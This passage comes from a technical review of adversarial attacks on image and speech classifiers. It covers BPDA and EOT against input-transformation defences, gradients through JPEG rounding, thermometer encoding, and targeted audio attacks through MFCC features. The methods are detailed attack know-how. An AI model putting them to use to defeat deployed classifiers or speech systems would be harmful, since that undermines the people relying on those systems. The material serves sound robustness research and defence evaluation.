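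If the same pixels get the wrong sign at every step, extra steps push them to the wrong edge of the budget, and the gain stays at a fifth. Averaging can remove random errors but not a systematic mismatch between h and g.

### Breaking five input transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* proposed defences that seemed well suited to stop gradient attacks. It tested five preprocessors on ImageNet:

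- Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges them, and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction keeps three bits per value.
- JPEG compression runs at quality 75.
- Total variance minimisation drops each pixel with probability 0.5, then rebuilds the image from the pixels that remain. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths out small perturbations.
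- Image quilting replaces each patch of 5 by 5 pixels with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

The paper argued that the last two were the hardest to attack because they are both random and non-differentiable. With a network trained on ordinary images, averaging over crops gave 40% to 60% accuracy under four attacks, and total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. The network's accuracy on clean images was 76%. Training on transformed images improved the defences. In these tests, though, the attacker either knew the network's weights but not the defence, or attacked a different network. The results therefore showed how well the transformations erase perturbations computed without taking them into account.

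Athalye and colleagues reproduced the paper's results, in which the strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy, and then attacked each transformation with full knowledge of it. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity function. For cropping, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the preprocessor. For total variance minimisation and quilting, they combined the two methods. Accuracy for the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. They add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

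The perturbation was also small, with a Euclidean length 1% of the image's. The text of Athalye and colleagues' paper gives this as a root mean square change of 0.05, but the summary table gives 0.005. Only the smaller figure is possible, because pixel values never exceed 1 and so the root mean square change can't exceed 0.01.

*Feature Distillation* (2018) reran the attack for 100 iterations and likewise found that bit-depth reduction, quilting and total variance minimisation gave no protection. It used the released attack code, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

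### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven, including the input transformations, relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack without added adversarial training. Perturbation budgets are in the max norm unless marked RMS (root mean square).

| Defence | Data | Budget | Main attack | Accuracy |
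|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 RMS | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
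| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 RMS | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Ordinary gradients | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | Ordinary gradients | 15% |

Attacking four of the seven defences required BPDA. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input's neighbours are spread around it, was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without using its gradient, by attacking the plain classifier until the classifier was very confident in the wrong label. The attacks fully broke six of the seven defences and partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image that a generative network can produce.

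Both defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients use adversarial training. Their accuracy under attack was modest but did not contradict their designers' claims. Athalye and colleagues studied a small sample from a single conference and left out two defences with mathematical proofs, so their tally is weak evidence of how common obfuscated gradients were elsewhere.

### Moving the output away from the input

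The straight-through estimator assumes g(x) ≈ x, and some designers responded by building preprocessors that violate this assumption. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, set four requirements for a preprocessor: it should keep the classifier's predictions, produce an image far from the original, behave randomly, and have no derivative.

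Their best version first applies a modified form of JPEG compression, which makes the preprocessing non-differentiable. It then divides the image into a grid, randomly stretches or squeezes the cells by up to 15%, and crops or pads the result back to its original size, which moves most pixels and drops some. The root mean square difference between the original and processed images was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for total variance minimisation. On 100 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly, accuracy was still 95% after preprocessing.

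Qiu and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and EOT combined, using a root mean square budget of 0.05. They took this figure from Athalye and colleagues' text, but it is probably ten times what Athalye and colleagues actually used. Even with this larger budget, accuracy was 58%, and only 7% of the targeted attacks succeeded.

They then tried what they call a semi-brute-force attack. It ignores the compression, uses EOT on the random distortion alone, checks whether the result still works after compression, and repeats if it doesn't. Accuracy was 40% after 50 rounds and 8% after 10,000 rounds, which took almost 20 hours. At that point, 90% of the targeted attacks succeeded.

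Qiu and colleagues think this attack needs too much computation to be practical. They also found that compressing the image three times kept the attack's success rate below 50% for all 10,000 rounds. But the fact that a defence takes longer to break doesn't mean it has fewer adversarial examples, which is why Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's computation. The 8% figure is therefore a better guide to the two-stage defence's robustness than the 58% figure.

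#### Distance is the wrong measure

BPDA needs the derivative of g to resemble the derivative of h. The distance between g(x) and x matters only indirectly. Adding 0.3 to every pixel value changes an image a lot, but the derivative is still exactly the identity, apart from any clipping. Shifting an image one pixel to the right can change it less, but the straight-through estimator then assigns each pixel its neighbour's gradient. The signs may be little better than random, so p may be close to 0.5.

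The attacker can work around the shift, though, because they know where each pixel went and can send its gradient back to the right place. They can do the same for the random grid once they have drawn a particular distortion. Used alone, the grid distortion resisted BPDA with the identity, but *FenceBox* (2020) reports that EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 20%.

This suggests an obvious attack on the combined defence that keeps the compression in the forward pass, treats it as the identity on the backward pass, differentiates through each random distortion exactly, and averages over many draws. Qiu and colleagues describe attacks that either approximate the whole preprocessor or ignore the compression when computing gradients, and they leave better targeting of the non-differentiable stage to future work. No outside attack on the combined defence seems to have been published,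 so its designers' own attack remains the best evidence against it.

#### Adversarial examples as preprocessing

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, preprocess each image by running a targeted attack against a small external network. The attack takes 13 sign steps from a random start and can change each pixel by up to 0.2. A second network, trained on images altered in this way, then classifies the result.

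They varied the external network and measured how far the average output of g was from the original image. They then attacked the whole pipeline on CIFAR-10, using the identity on the backward pass.

| External network | Distance from x | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| Trained for 2 epochs | 0.036 | 82.4% | 40.0% |
| Trained for 10 epochs | 0.130 | 82.4% | 62.3% |
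| Adversarially trained | 0.272 | 82.9% | 80.5% |

(The last distance is larger than the 0.2 that g allows, so the distances may be on a different pixel scale.)

The pattern fits the claim that the straight-through estimator fails as g moves away from the identity. It doesn't show that adversarial examples became rarer, because the attack also became less suitable with each row.

Other approximations did no better. Replacing each sign function inside g with a smooth curve worked when g took one or two steps, but failed beyond about five because the errors built up. Xiao and Zheng also trained a network to imitate g, but it overfitted, and attacks using its gradients lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

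Their most effective attack made adversarial examples on an independently trained network and transferred them to the defended one. This left accuracy at 78.1%, compared with 80.2% under the best BPDA attack. Athalye and colleagues list an attack without access to the model beating one with full access as a sign of obfuscated gradients, so the defence's true robustness could be well below 78%. No later attack on this defence seems to have been published, as with the grid distortion.

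### Building a better approximation

If the identity is too crude, an attacker can use a closer approximation. The safest way is to split the preprocessor into stages, use exact derivatives where they exist, and approximate only the remaining stages. Some of these have a natural smooth version, such as a soft curve in place of the rounding in JPEG. For others, the attacker can train a neural network to copy the stage's output.

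A replacement function can closely match the output of the preprocessing step and still have a bad derivative. The function h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from the identity by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. An attacker who used that slope would often move pixels in the wrong direction.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much the choice matters for BaRT, a defence that applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. BaRT's original evaluation used trained networks to approximate most of the transformations. Sitawarin et al. attacked their own version of BaRT on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and changed only how the attack computed gradients through the transformations. The table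 gives accuracy under attack.

| Backward pass | All 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trained approximations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained otherwise | 25.2% | n/a |
| Exact | n/a | 26.1% |

The trained approximations worked less well than ignoring the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of their small approximating networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping can move a pixel much further across a 224 by 224 image. The networks had also trained on clean images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had altered. And since the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

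Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future defences of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can attack them with exact gradients.

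## Attacking through JPEG compression

Splitting a preprocessor into stages suits JPEG compression because nearly all of JPEG's stages have exact derivatives. The main exception is a single rounding step. Attackers have tried several smooth replacements for it, and the choice of replacement greatly affects the strength of the attack.

### The compression pipeline

A JPEG encoder turns an image into a compact file, and a decoder turns the file back into an image. For a colour image with values from 0 to 255, the encoder usually works as follows:

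1. Convert red, green and blue into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which are also weighted sums plus a constant.
2. Replace each 2 by 2 square of colour values with its average (chroma subsampling), since people see less detail in colour than in brightness.
3. Subtract 128 from every value and cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8.
4. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from completely flat to very finely striped.
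5. Divide each of the 64 coefficients by its own entry in a quantisation table.
6. Round each result to the nearest whole number.

If s_yx is the value in row y and column x of a block, the coefficient for vertical frequency v and horizontal frequency u is

F_vu = ¼ C_u C_v Σ_x Σ_y s_yx cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where C_0 = 1/√2 and every other C is 1. The encoder then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss, so an attacker can ignore the packing.

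The decoder multiplies each whole number by its table entry, inverts the DCT, enlarges the colour channels and converts the result back to red, green and blue. The JPEG standard, ISO/IEC (1993), also requires the decoder to add back the 128 and clamp the values to the permitted range.

The first five encoding steps are linear apart from constants, so their derivatives are exact and never change. The sixth step, rounding, blocks the gradient. The decoder's final rounding to whole pixel levels also blocks it, but changes each value by at most half a level, so treating it as the identity introduces little error.

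ISO/IEC give two quantisation tables, one for brightness and one for colour, and describe them as examples only. Most encoders start from them anyway. This is the brightness table:

| v \ u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
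| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The familiar quality setting is a convention of encoder software. Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, a master's thesis, sets out the usual rule. For quality q, the scale S is 5000/q if q is below 50 and 200 − 2q otherwise, and each table entry becomes

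Q = ⌊(S × Q_standard + 50) / 100⌋, limited to the range from 1 to 255

with S also rounded down. Quality 50 leaves the table unchanged, quality 25 roughly doubles it and quality 75 roughly halves it. The first entry, 16, becomes 32 at quality 25 and 8 at quality 75.

### How much of a perturbation survives

The DCT preserves Euclidean length, so it is easy to estimate how rounding affects a sign perturbation. If an attack moves the brightness of each of the 64 pixels in a block up or down by ε, the perturbation's length is √64 × ε = 8ε. If the change is spread evenly over the block's 64 DCT coefficients, each one changes by about ε.

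At quality 50, the table entry for the highest frequency is 99, so its coefficient rounds to zero until it passes 49.5. Most photographs have almost no content at that frequency, so the coefficient starts near zero. A perturbation of 8 levels spread evenly across frequencies changes it by about 8, and rounding removes that change completely. But an attacker who gives the whole block the sign pattern of that frequency's cosine changes the coefficient by about 6.6ε, or 53, which survives rounding. JPEG therefore removes many, but not all, perturbations within the budget.

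Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. A coefficient of 37 with a table entry of 16 gives 37/16 = 2.3125, which rounds to 2 and decodes to 32. Raising the coefficient by 3.1 to 40.1 gives 2.506, which rounds to 3 and decodes to 48, an increase of 16.

### JPEG as a defence

The first studies of JPEG as a defence used attacks that ignored the compression. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with FGSM and then compressed the resulting images at quality 75. They measured the average probability the network gave to its original label.

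On clean images this probability was about 0.6. A perturbation of one level reduced it to below 0.15, and compression raised it back to just over 0.4. For perturbations of 5 and 10 levels, compression made almost no difference.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any small disturbance would have helped as much as JPEG. They shuffled the positions of the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added the shuffled changes to the attacked images. This lowered the average probability even further than the attack alone had. JPEG's benefit therefore depends on the structure of its changes, not only on their size.

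They suggested that the network had learned from JPEG images, and that FGSM moves an image away from that set while compression moves it back, but they regarded this as unsettled. The coefficient arithmetic roughly fits the result. At quality 75, the quantization table's brightness entries run from 5 to 61, so a typical change of 1 rarely stops a near-zero coefficient from rounding to zero, while a change of 10 easily does so at low frequencies.

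Das and colleagues proposed JPEG compression as a defence in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017). Shin and Song pointed out in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017) that this early work had not considered attacks that adapt to the compression, and they built one.

### Replacing the rounding step

After rounding and decoding, a coefficient F becomes Q × r(F/Q), where Q is the coefficient's entry in the quantization table and r is the rounding function. The derivative with respect to F is r′(F/Q). The factors of Q outside the function cancel, so Q affects the gradient only by determining where F/Q falls between two whole numbers.

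The straight-through estimator sets r′ to 1 everywhere. Since the inverse DCT undoes the DCT, the codec then acts almost like the identity on the backward pass, apart from the averaging of the colour channels. The attacker gets a gradient, but it contains no information about which coefficients are close to changing.

Shin and Song instead used a cubic approximation:

r(x) ≈ round(x) + (x − round(x))³

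The approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, and its slope is 3(x − round(x))². For the coefficient of 37, x − round(x) is 0.3125 and the slope is 0.29. The slope is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them, so the gradient gives most weight to the coefficients that a small change can cause to round to a different whole number.

Other replacements come largely from work on training networks through JPEG. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) built a JPEG simulator around a Fourier series, which approximates the staircase with a sum of waves. The version that Reich tested has ten terms:

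r(x) ≈ x − Σ_{k=1}^{10} [(−1)^{k+1} / (kπ)] sin(2πkx)

Soft rounding connects the steps with S-shaped curves, such as a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent (tanh). *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) lists another option among its baselines: adding random noise, whose range equals the quantization table entry, instead of rounding. This also gives a slope of 1.

The table compares the slopes for three coefficients, all with a table entry of 16. The next cut-off is at 40.

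| Replacement | Coefficient 33 | Coefficient 37 | Coefficient 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 60 | 0.00 | 0.0008 | 1.35 |
| Tanh, equal to a sigmoid of steepness 10 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.27 |
| Fourier series, ten terms | −0.57 | −0.35 | −4.26 |

The Fourier series, an approximation that people have used in practice, has a slope with the wrong sign for all three. Its value stays fairly close to the staircase, but its waves make the slope negative for about 48% of inputs.

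These differences matter even to a sign attack. The gradient at each pixel is a sum over all the coefficients in the block, so changing their relative weights can change the sign of the sum.

### Images that JPEG has already compressed

The cubic approximation can also give a zero gradient, as true rounding does, if the image has just come out of a JPEG decoder that used the same table and the same grid of blocks. For a coefficient F = Q(n + u), where Q is its table entry, n is the whole number nearest F/Q and u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope of the approximation is 3u². Every coefficient of such an image should be an exact multiple of its table entry, which makes u, and therefore the slope, zero for all of them.

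In practice the decoder rounds the pixels to whole levels, which moves the coefficients slightly off the multiples. For a greyscale image, this rounding error has a variance of about 1/12 per pixel. The DCT preserves the total, so each coefficient's error also has a variance of about 1/12, and u² averages 1/(12Q²). The average slope is therefore

3 × 1/(12Q²) = 0.25/Q²

If the coefficients were spread evenly between multiples, u² would average 1/12 and the slope would average 0.25. Earlier compression at the same quality therefore divides the average slope by Q², which is 256 for an entry of 16 and 14,641 for an entry of 121.

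Shrinking all the slopes by the same factor would not affect a sign attack, but these slopes shrink very unevenly. The first step therefore depends mostly on the coefficients with the smallest quantization table entries, weighted by the errors left by pixel rounding. A random start avoids this problem by moving the coefficients away from multiples of their table entries. Using the straight-through slope for the first step would also work.

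Resizing an image, or cropping it out of line with JPEG's block grid, has the same effect as a random start. Dziugaite et al. and Shin and Song both resized their ImageNet images before attacking them, so this weakness probably had little effect on their results. It matters more for an attacker who perturbs a JPEG file at its original size.

### One quality or several

Shin and Song tested their attack on a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They computed gradients through the cubic approximation and then measured success with a real JPEG encoder and decoder. (Two misprints in the appendix can trip up anyone who copies it. The table entry of 101 appears as 10, and the constant C for nonzero frequencies appears as 0 instead of 1, which would delete every coefficient except the flat one.)

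The next table shows the success rate of ten-step targeted I-FGSM at a budget of 7/255. Each row is a model used to compute gradients, and each column is a defence.

| Gradients computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

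An attacker who ignored the compression almost never succeeded against JPEG quality 25. Accounting for compression at that quality when computing the gradient raised the success rate to 64.5%, but the resulting images rarely worked against anything else, including the undefended network. A similar attack tuned to quality 75, with a perturbation budget of 9/255, succeeded on 94.6% of images at that quality and 6.0% at quality 50.

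A change that is just large enough to cross a cut-off in one table may cross none in another. For example, raising the coefficient of 37 to 40.1 changes the decoded value from 32 to 48 at quality 50. At quality 25, where the table entry is 32, both values decode to 32. At quality 75, where the entry is 8, both decode to 40.

The last row uses an ensemble, which combines the gradients from the three qualities and the plain network. For an untargeted attack, if L_i is the loss through version i, its gradient gets the weight

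1 − exp(L_i) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

With losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the weights are about 0.13, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.96. The attack therefore gives little weight to a version it already fools and more to the others.

The ensemble beat the specialised attack even at quality 25, though its perturbations were slightly larger in Euclidean length. It did not have this advantage in untargeted attacks. At a budget of one level, the specialised I-FGSM reduced accuracy at quality 25 to 12.9%, compared with 27.9% for the ensemble. The defence also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 70.7% without compression to 60.2% at quality 25.

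Shin and Song summarise the targeted result as a 691-fold improvement, from 0.1% to 69.1%. The ratio depends on a baseline of one success in 1,000 images, so the percentages are more informative.

#### Searching for the quality setting

An ensemble needs a gradient for each of its JPEG quality settings at every step. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza et al., 2025) instead describes a method that queries the target system once for each image, then searches for the single setting that best suits that system. The method uses this setting in a constrained optimisation attack, which balances success against visible change.

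In a white-box comparison, an ordinary attack of this type succeeded on 6.1%, 10.9% and 22.1% of images at JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90. Adding a JPEG approximation with one fixed quality raised the rate to 66.4% at quality 80, but the rate was only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at quality 90. With the search, the rate was between 64% and 67% at all three qualities. Average distortion also rose from 0.068 to 0.121, so some of the gain may come from larger perturbations. The computing cost has not yet been compared with that of an ensemble.

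### Fidelity and attack strength

An approximation of JPEG can be faithful in its output, its gradients, or both. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) aimed to improve both over earlier approximations.

Earlier approximations left out several details of JPEG besides rounding. Real encoders round the scaled quantization table entries down to whole numbers and keep them between 1 and 255, and real decoders clamp the final pixel values. At quality 1, the scaling rule raises every brightness entry to at least 500, which the limit then reduces to 255. Shin and Song's version doesn't have this limit, so it discards far more of the image than a real encoder would.

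Reich and colleagues measured how closely each method matched real JPEG using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means about half the squared error. Their best version scored 3.47 dB higher than the best earlier method on average, and 9.51 dB higher under strong compression.

Reich's thesis, which covers the same work in more detail, shows that little of this gain carries over to attacks. The test used ten-step I-FGSM with a budget of 3 levels against a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images. Averaged over JPEG qualities from 1 to 99, accuracy was 66.83% without an attack, 15.11% with gradients from Shin and Song's approximation, and 14.39% with gradients from the improved one. The highest-fidelity version, which uses true rounding in the forward pass and the cubic's slope in the backward pass, gave 15.02%.

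Changing the replacement for rounding had a much larger effect. In the following results, everything else in the improved approximation stays the same.

| Replacement | PSNR | Accuracy, all qualities | Accuracy, qualities 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 42.60 dB | 14.39% | 7.97% |
| Sigmoid | 42.29 dB | 20.28% | 6.34% |
| Tanh | 38.51 dB | 22.52% | 15.20% |
| Linear, slope 0.1 | 42.37 dB | 25.69% | 22.41% |
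| Fourier series | 41.28 dB | 39.53% | 20.16% |

The linear version is nearly as faithful as the cubic but produces a much weaker attack. The Fourier series is about 3 dB more faithful than tanh but produces by far the weakest attack. Reich attributes this to the series' repeated changes of direction, which is consistent with the negative slopes in the worked example. Under very strong compression, the sigmoid does slightly better than the cubic.

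The linear row also bears on the straight-through estimator. A sign attack ignores overall scale, so a constant slope of 0.1 should produce almost the same steps as a constant slope of 1. Reich also tested the straight-through slope directly, with true rounding on the forward pass, and accuracy was 25.30%, compared with 7.22% for the cubic slope. The thesis labels this comparison as using a budget of 3 levels, but 7.22% matches its result elsewhere for 9 levels, so the budget is uncertain. The straight-through slope gives the weaker attack in either case, because the cubic slope gives 15.02% at 3 levels.

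The earlier result that the straight-through slope is exactly right for a rounded value averaged over noise requires noise as wide as the rounding interval. With a budget of 3 levels, a typical brightness coefficient moves by about 3 and none can move by more than 24, while many table entries, which set the rounding intervals, are far larger. The straight-through gradient therefore gives full weight to coefficients that the attacker can't push across a rounding threshold.

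The straight-through attack by Athalye and colleagues still defeated JPEG compression at quality 75, so a weaker gradient does not make JPEG a strong defence.

### Protecting photographs

The same mathematics can help people stop others from misusing their pictures. DreamBooth adapts an image generator to a particular person from as few as four to eight photographs, and others can use it to make deepfakes. Several protection tools add a small perturbation to photographs before their owners publish them, so that a generator trained on them learns the person's appearance badly. Social networks usually compress uploads with JPEG, which can weaken the perturbation.

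In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) compute the perturbation by passing gradients through JPEG compression. They use sign steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 8/255 to raise the generator's denoising loss, which measures how badly it reconstructs a noisy image. Each step averages normalised gradients over four random transformations, most of which include JPEG with straight-through rounding. They lower the minimum JPEG quality gradually, from 95 to 50 over the first 100 of 200 steps, because strong compression made the early gradients unstable.

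#### Is the method new?

Fardin and colleagues claim to be the first to optimise adversarial perturbations by using the straight-through estimator on the full JPEG pipeline. They also claim to be the first to make perturbations survive JPEG compression by passing gradients through a differentiable version of it.

Earlier work contradicts both claims. Shin and Song passed gradients through a differentiable JPEG for this purpose in 2017. Reich's thesis, submitted in October 2023, reports attacks through a full JPEG pipeline with true rounding in the forward pass and a constant slope of 1 in the backward pass, which is the same construction. Fardin and colleagues cite the conference paper from that project but describe it as research on image quality. Its abstract reports adversarial attacks.

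*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) had already addressed social networks, using a differentiable JPEG layer with a smooth replacement for rounding and a quality setting chosen from data. Fardin and colleagues may still be the first to combine straight-through JPEG with protection against DreamBooth.

#### How strong is the evidence?

In a small proof of concept on four face images, Fardin and colleagues compared their method with PhotoGuard, an earlier protection tool that they ran without JPEG in its optimisation. Their method produced a higher denoising loss at all nine quality settings, by about 0.12 on average. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.05 to 0.18, and at quality 60 the losses were almost equal, at 0.320 for their method and 0.304 for PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard's images had a lower loss than unprotected ones at five of the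 nine settings, which suggests the measure is noisy.

They also report that 91.3% of the perturbation survives compression, compared with about 35% for their unprotected baseline. This score combines how well compression preserves the perturbation's direction and size, so it doesn't show whether the surviving part still disrupts a generator. They acknowledge that they had not yet trained DreamBooth on the protected photographs and judged the results. The manuscript still contains a drafting note under the main results to fill in exact numbers.

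Fardin and colleagues checked that gradients flow through JPEG by comparing true rounding, which gave a gradient of zero, with the straight-through version, which gave a nonzero gradient at every pixel. This is weak evidence that the gradient is useful, because a slope of 1 makes a nonzero gradient almost certain either way. They leave an experiment separating the effect of straight-through rounding from that of the random transformations for later work. Reich's results suggest including the cubic slope in that comparison.

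## Attacking through encodings and feature extractors

The straight-through estimator copies the classifier's gradient back to the input value by value, so it works only if the preprocessor's output has the same size and layout as its input. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction meet this condition. The estimator fails for an encoding that turns each pixel into ten numbers, a speech system that turns 16,000 sound samples a second into 50 short lists of coefficients, and a malware detector that turns a program into a list of yes-or-no entries. In these cases, the attacker must either build an approximation of the preprocessor for the backward pass of BPDA, or change z directly and look for an input that produces the changed z.

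### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value x with a row of l ones and zeros:

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1 to l

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 has the code 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds 0.1 through 0.6 but not 0.7. The designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

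Each entry is a threshold, so its true derivative is zero except at the cut-off. Athalye and colleagues replaced it on the backward pass with

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers the code. (The paper prints "floor", or rounding down, which would turn all ten entries into zeros.) The slope of τ̂ is 1 for the entries that are on and 0 for the rest. If u_k is the classifier's gradient for entry k, the pixel's gradient is therefore

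v = Σ u_k, over every k with k/l < x

which for 0.66 means adding up u_1 to u_6.

This gradient is crude. A pixel at 0.68 with a budget of 0.031 can change its code only by rising past 0.7, which switches on the seventh entry. The effect on the classifier depends on u_7, which v leaves out. If u_1 to u_6 add up to 0.5 and u_7 is −0.3, the attack raises the pixel and probably lowers the loss. A sign attack can still work despite many such mistakes, though, and this one succeeded.

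The designers had tested their defence with their own attack, which searched over the discrete codes. Under that attack, the model without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% at that budget and to 1% at half the budget. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with the designers' weaker attack, which had not prepared the model for a stronger one.

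There was already a warning sign in the designers' own results, where adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model reduced it only to 80%.

### Speech features

Many speech systems first convert sound into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of its spectrum:

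1. Cut the waveform into short frames and multiply each by a window, usually one that fades towards both ends.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to each frame and compute the power at each frequency.
3. Add up the power within a set of overlapping triangular bands, the mel filters, whose spacing roughly follows human hearing.
4. Take the logarithm of each band's total.
5. Apply a cosine transform to the logarithms.

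The Fourier transform produces complex numbers, but Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2021), in *Learnable MFCCs for Speaker Verification*, write it as two real matrices, F_re and F_im. For a single frame x, the whole extractor becomes

c = D log( M[ (F_re W x)² + (F_im W x)² ] )

where W applies the window, M the mel filters and D the cosine transform, and the squares and logarithms act on each entry separately. Nothing here rounds or jumps. Let u be the gradient with respect to c, and m the list of band totals. The chain rule gives

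p = Mᵀ[ (Dᵀu) / m ]

∇_x L = 2Wᵀ( F_reᵀ[p × (F_re W x)] + F_imᵀ[p × (F_im W x)] )

with the division and the multiplications by p done entry by entry. Where frames overlap, a sample's gradient is the sum of its gradients from each frame.

Liu and colleagues used these derivatives to train a system that verifies speakers' identities, rather than to attack one. When they made the system's Fourier matrix trainable, its equal error rate (the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) fell from 4.64% to 4.33% on one test set.

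An attacker seldom has to write a differentiable feature extractor. *TorchAudio* (2021) provides spectrograms and MFCCs as network building blocks, and Roy, Liang and Herremans (2026), in *nnAudio 2*, describe differentiable audio front ends as standard in deep learning for music. If a speech system gives no gradient at this stage, it probably computes its features in an outside library.

The gradient is exact at the current input but can become inaccurate after a small change, because the logarithm curves sharply for quiet sounds. For a frequency component with an amplitude of 0.01, the slope of the log power is 2/0.01 = 200, so a linear approximation predicts that raising the amplitude by 0.1 will add 20. The true increase is log(0.0121/0.0001), or about 4.8.

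#### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, carried the gradient through the MFCC step to the raw waveform. Their target was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that outputs a probability for every character in each of 50 frames a second. A phrase can spread over the frames in many ways, and the CTC loss is minus the logarithm of their total probability. For a target phrase t, they minimised

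‖δ‖₂² + c × L(x + δ, t)

while keeping the loudest value of δ under a limit, and lowered the limit each time they found a solution. They used the Adam optimiser instead of sign steps, for up to 5,000 iterations.

They took 100 recordings and tried ten wrong phrases for each. Every attack produced exactly the chosen phrase. The average distortion was −31 decibels relative to the recording, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but generating ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes per example.

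A second loss, which did not penalize characters that already matched the target, cut the distortion to −38 decibels. These examples worked reliably only against a decoder that takes the most likely character in each frame. A decoder that compares several candidate phrases often produced output that was close to the target but not identical.

FGSM could cause transcription errors but could not make the system transcribe a chosen phrase. Moving the audio along the sign direction at first reduced the loss faster than moving it towards a known adversarial example, but the loss then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinearity of the MFCC step and of the recurrent network.

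MP3 compression returns a waveform of the same length, so the attack could again use the straight-through estimator. The resulting examples remained adversarial after compression but needed about 15 decibels more distortion, or roughly 5.6 times the amplitude. None of the attacks worked when a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. These are historical results from a network with no defence.

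#### Speech models in 2025 and 2026

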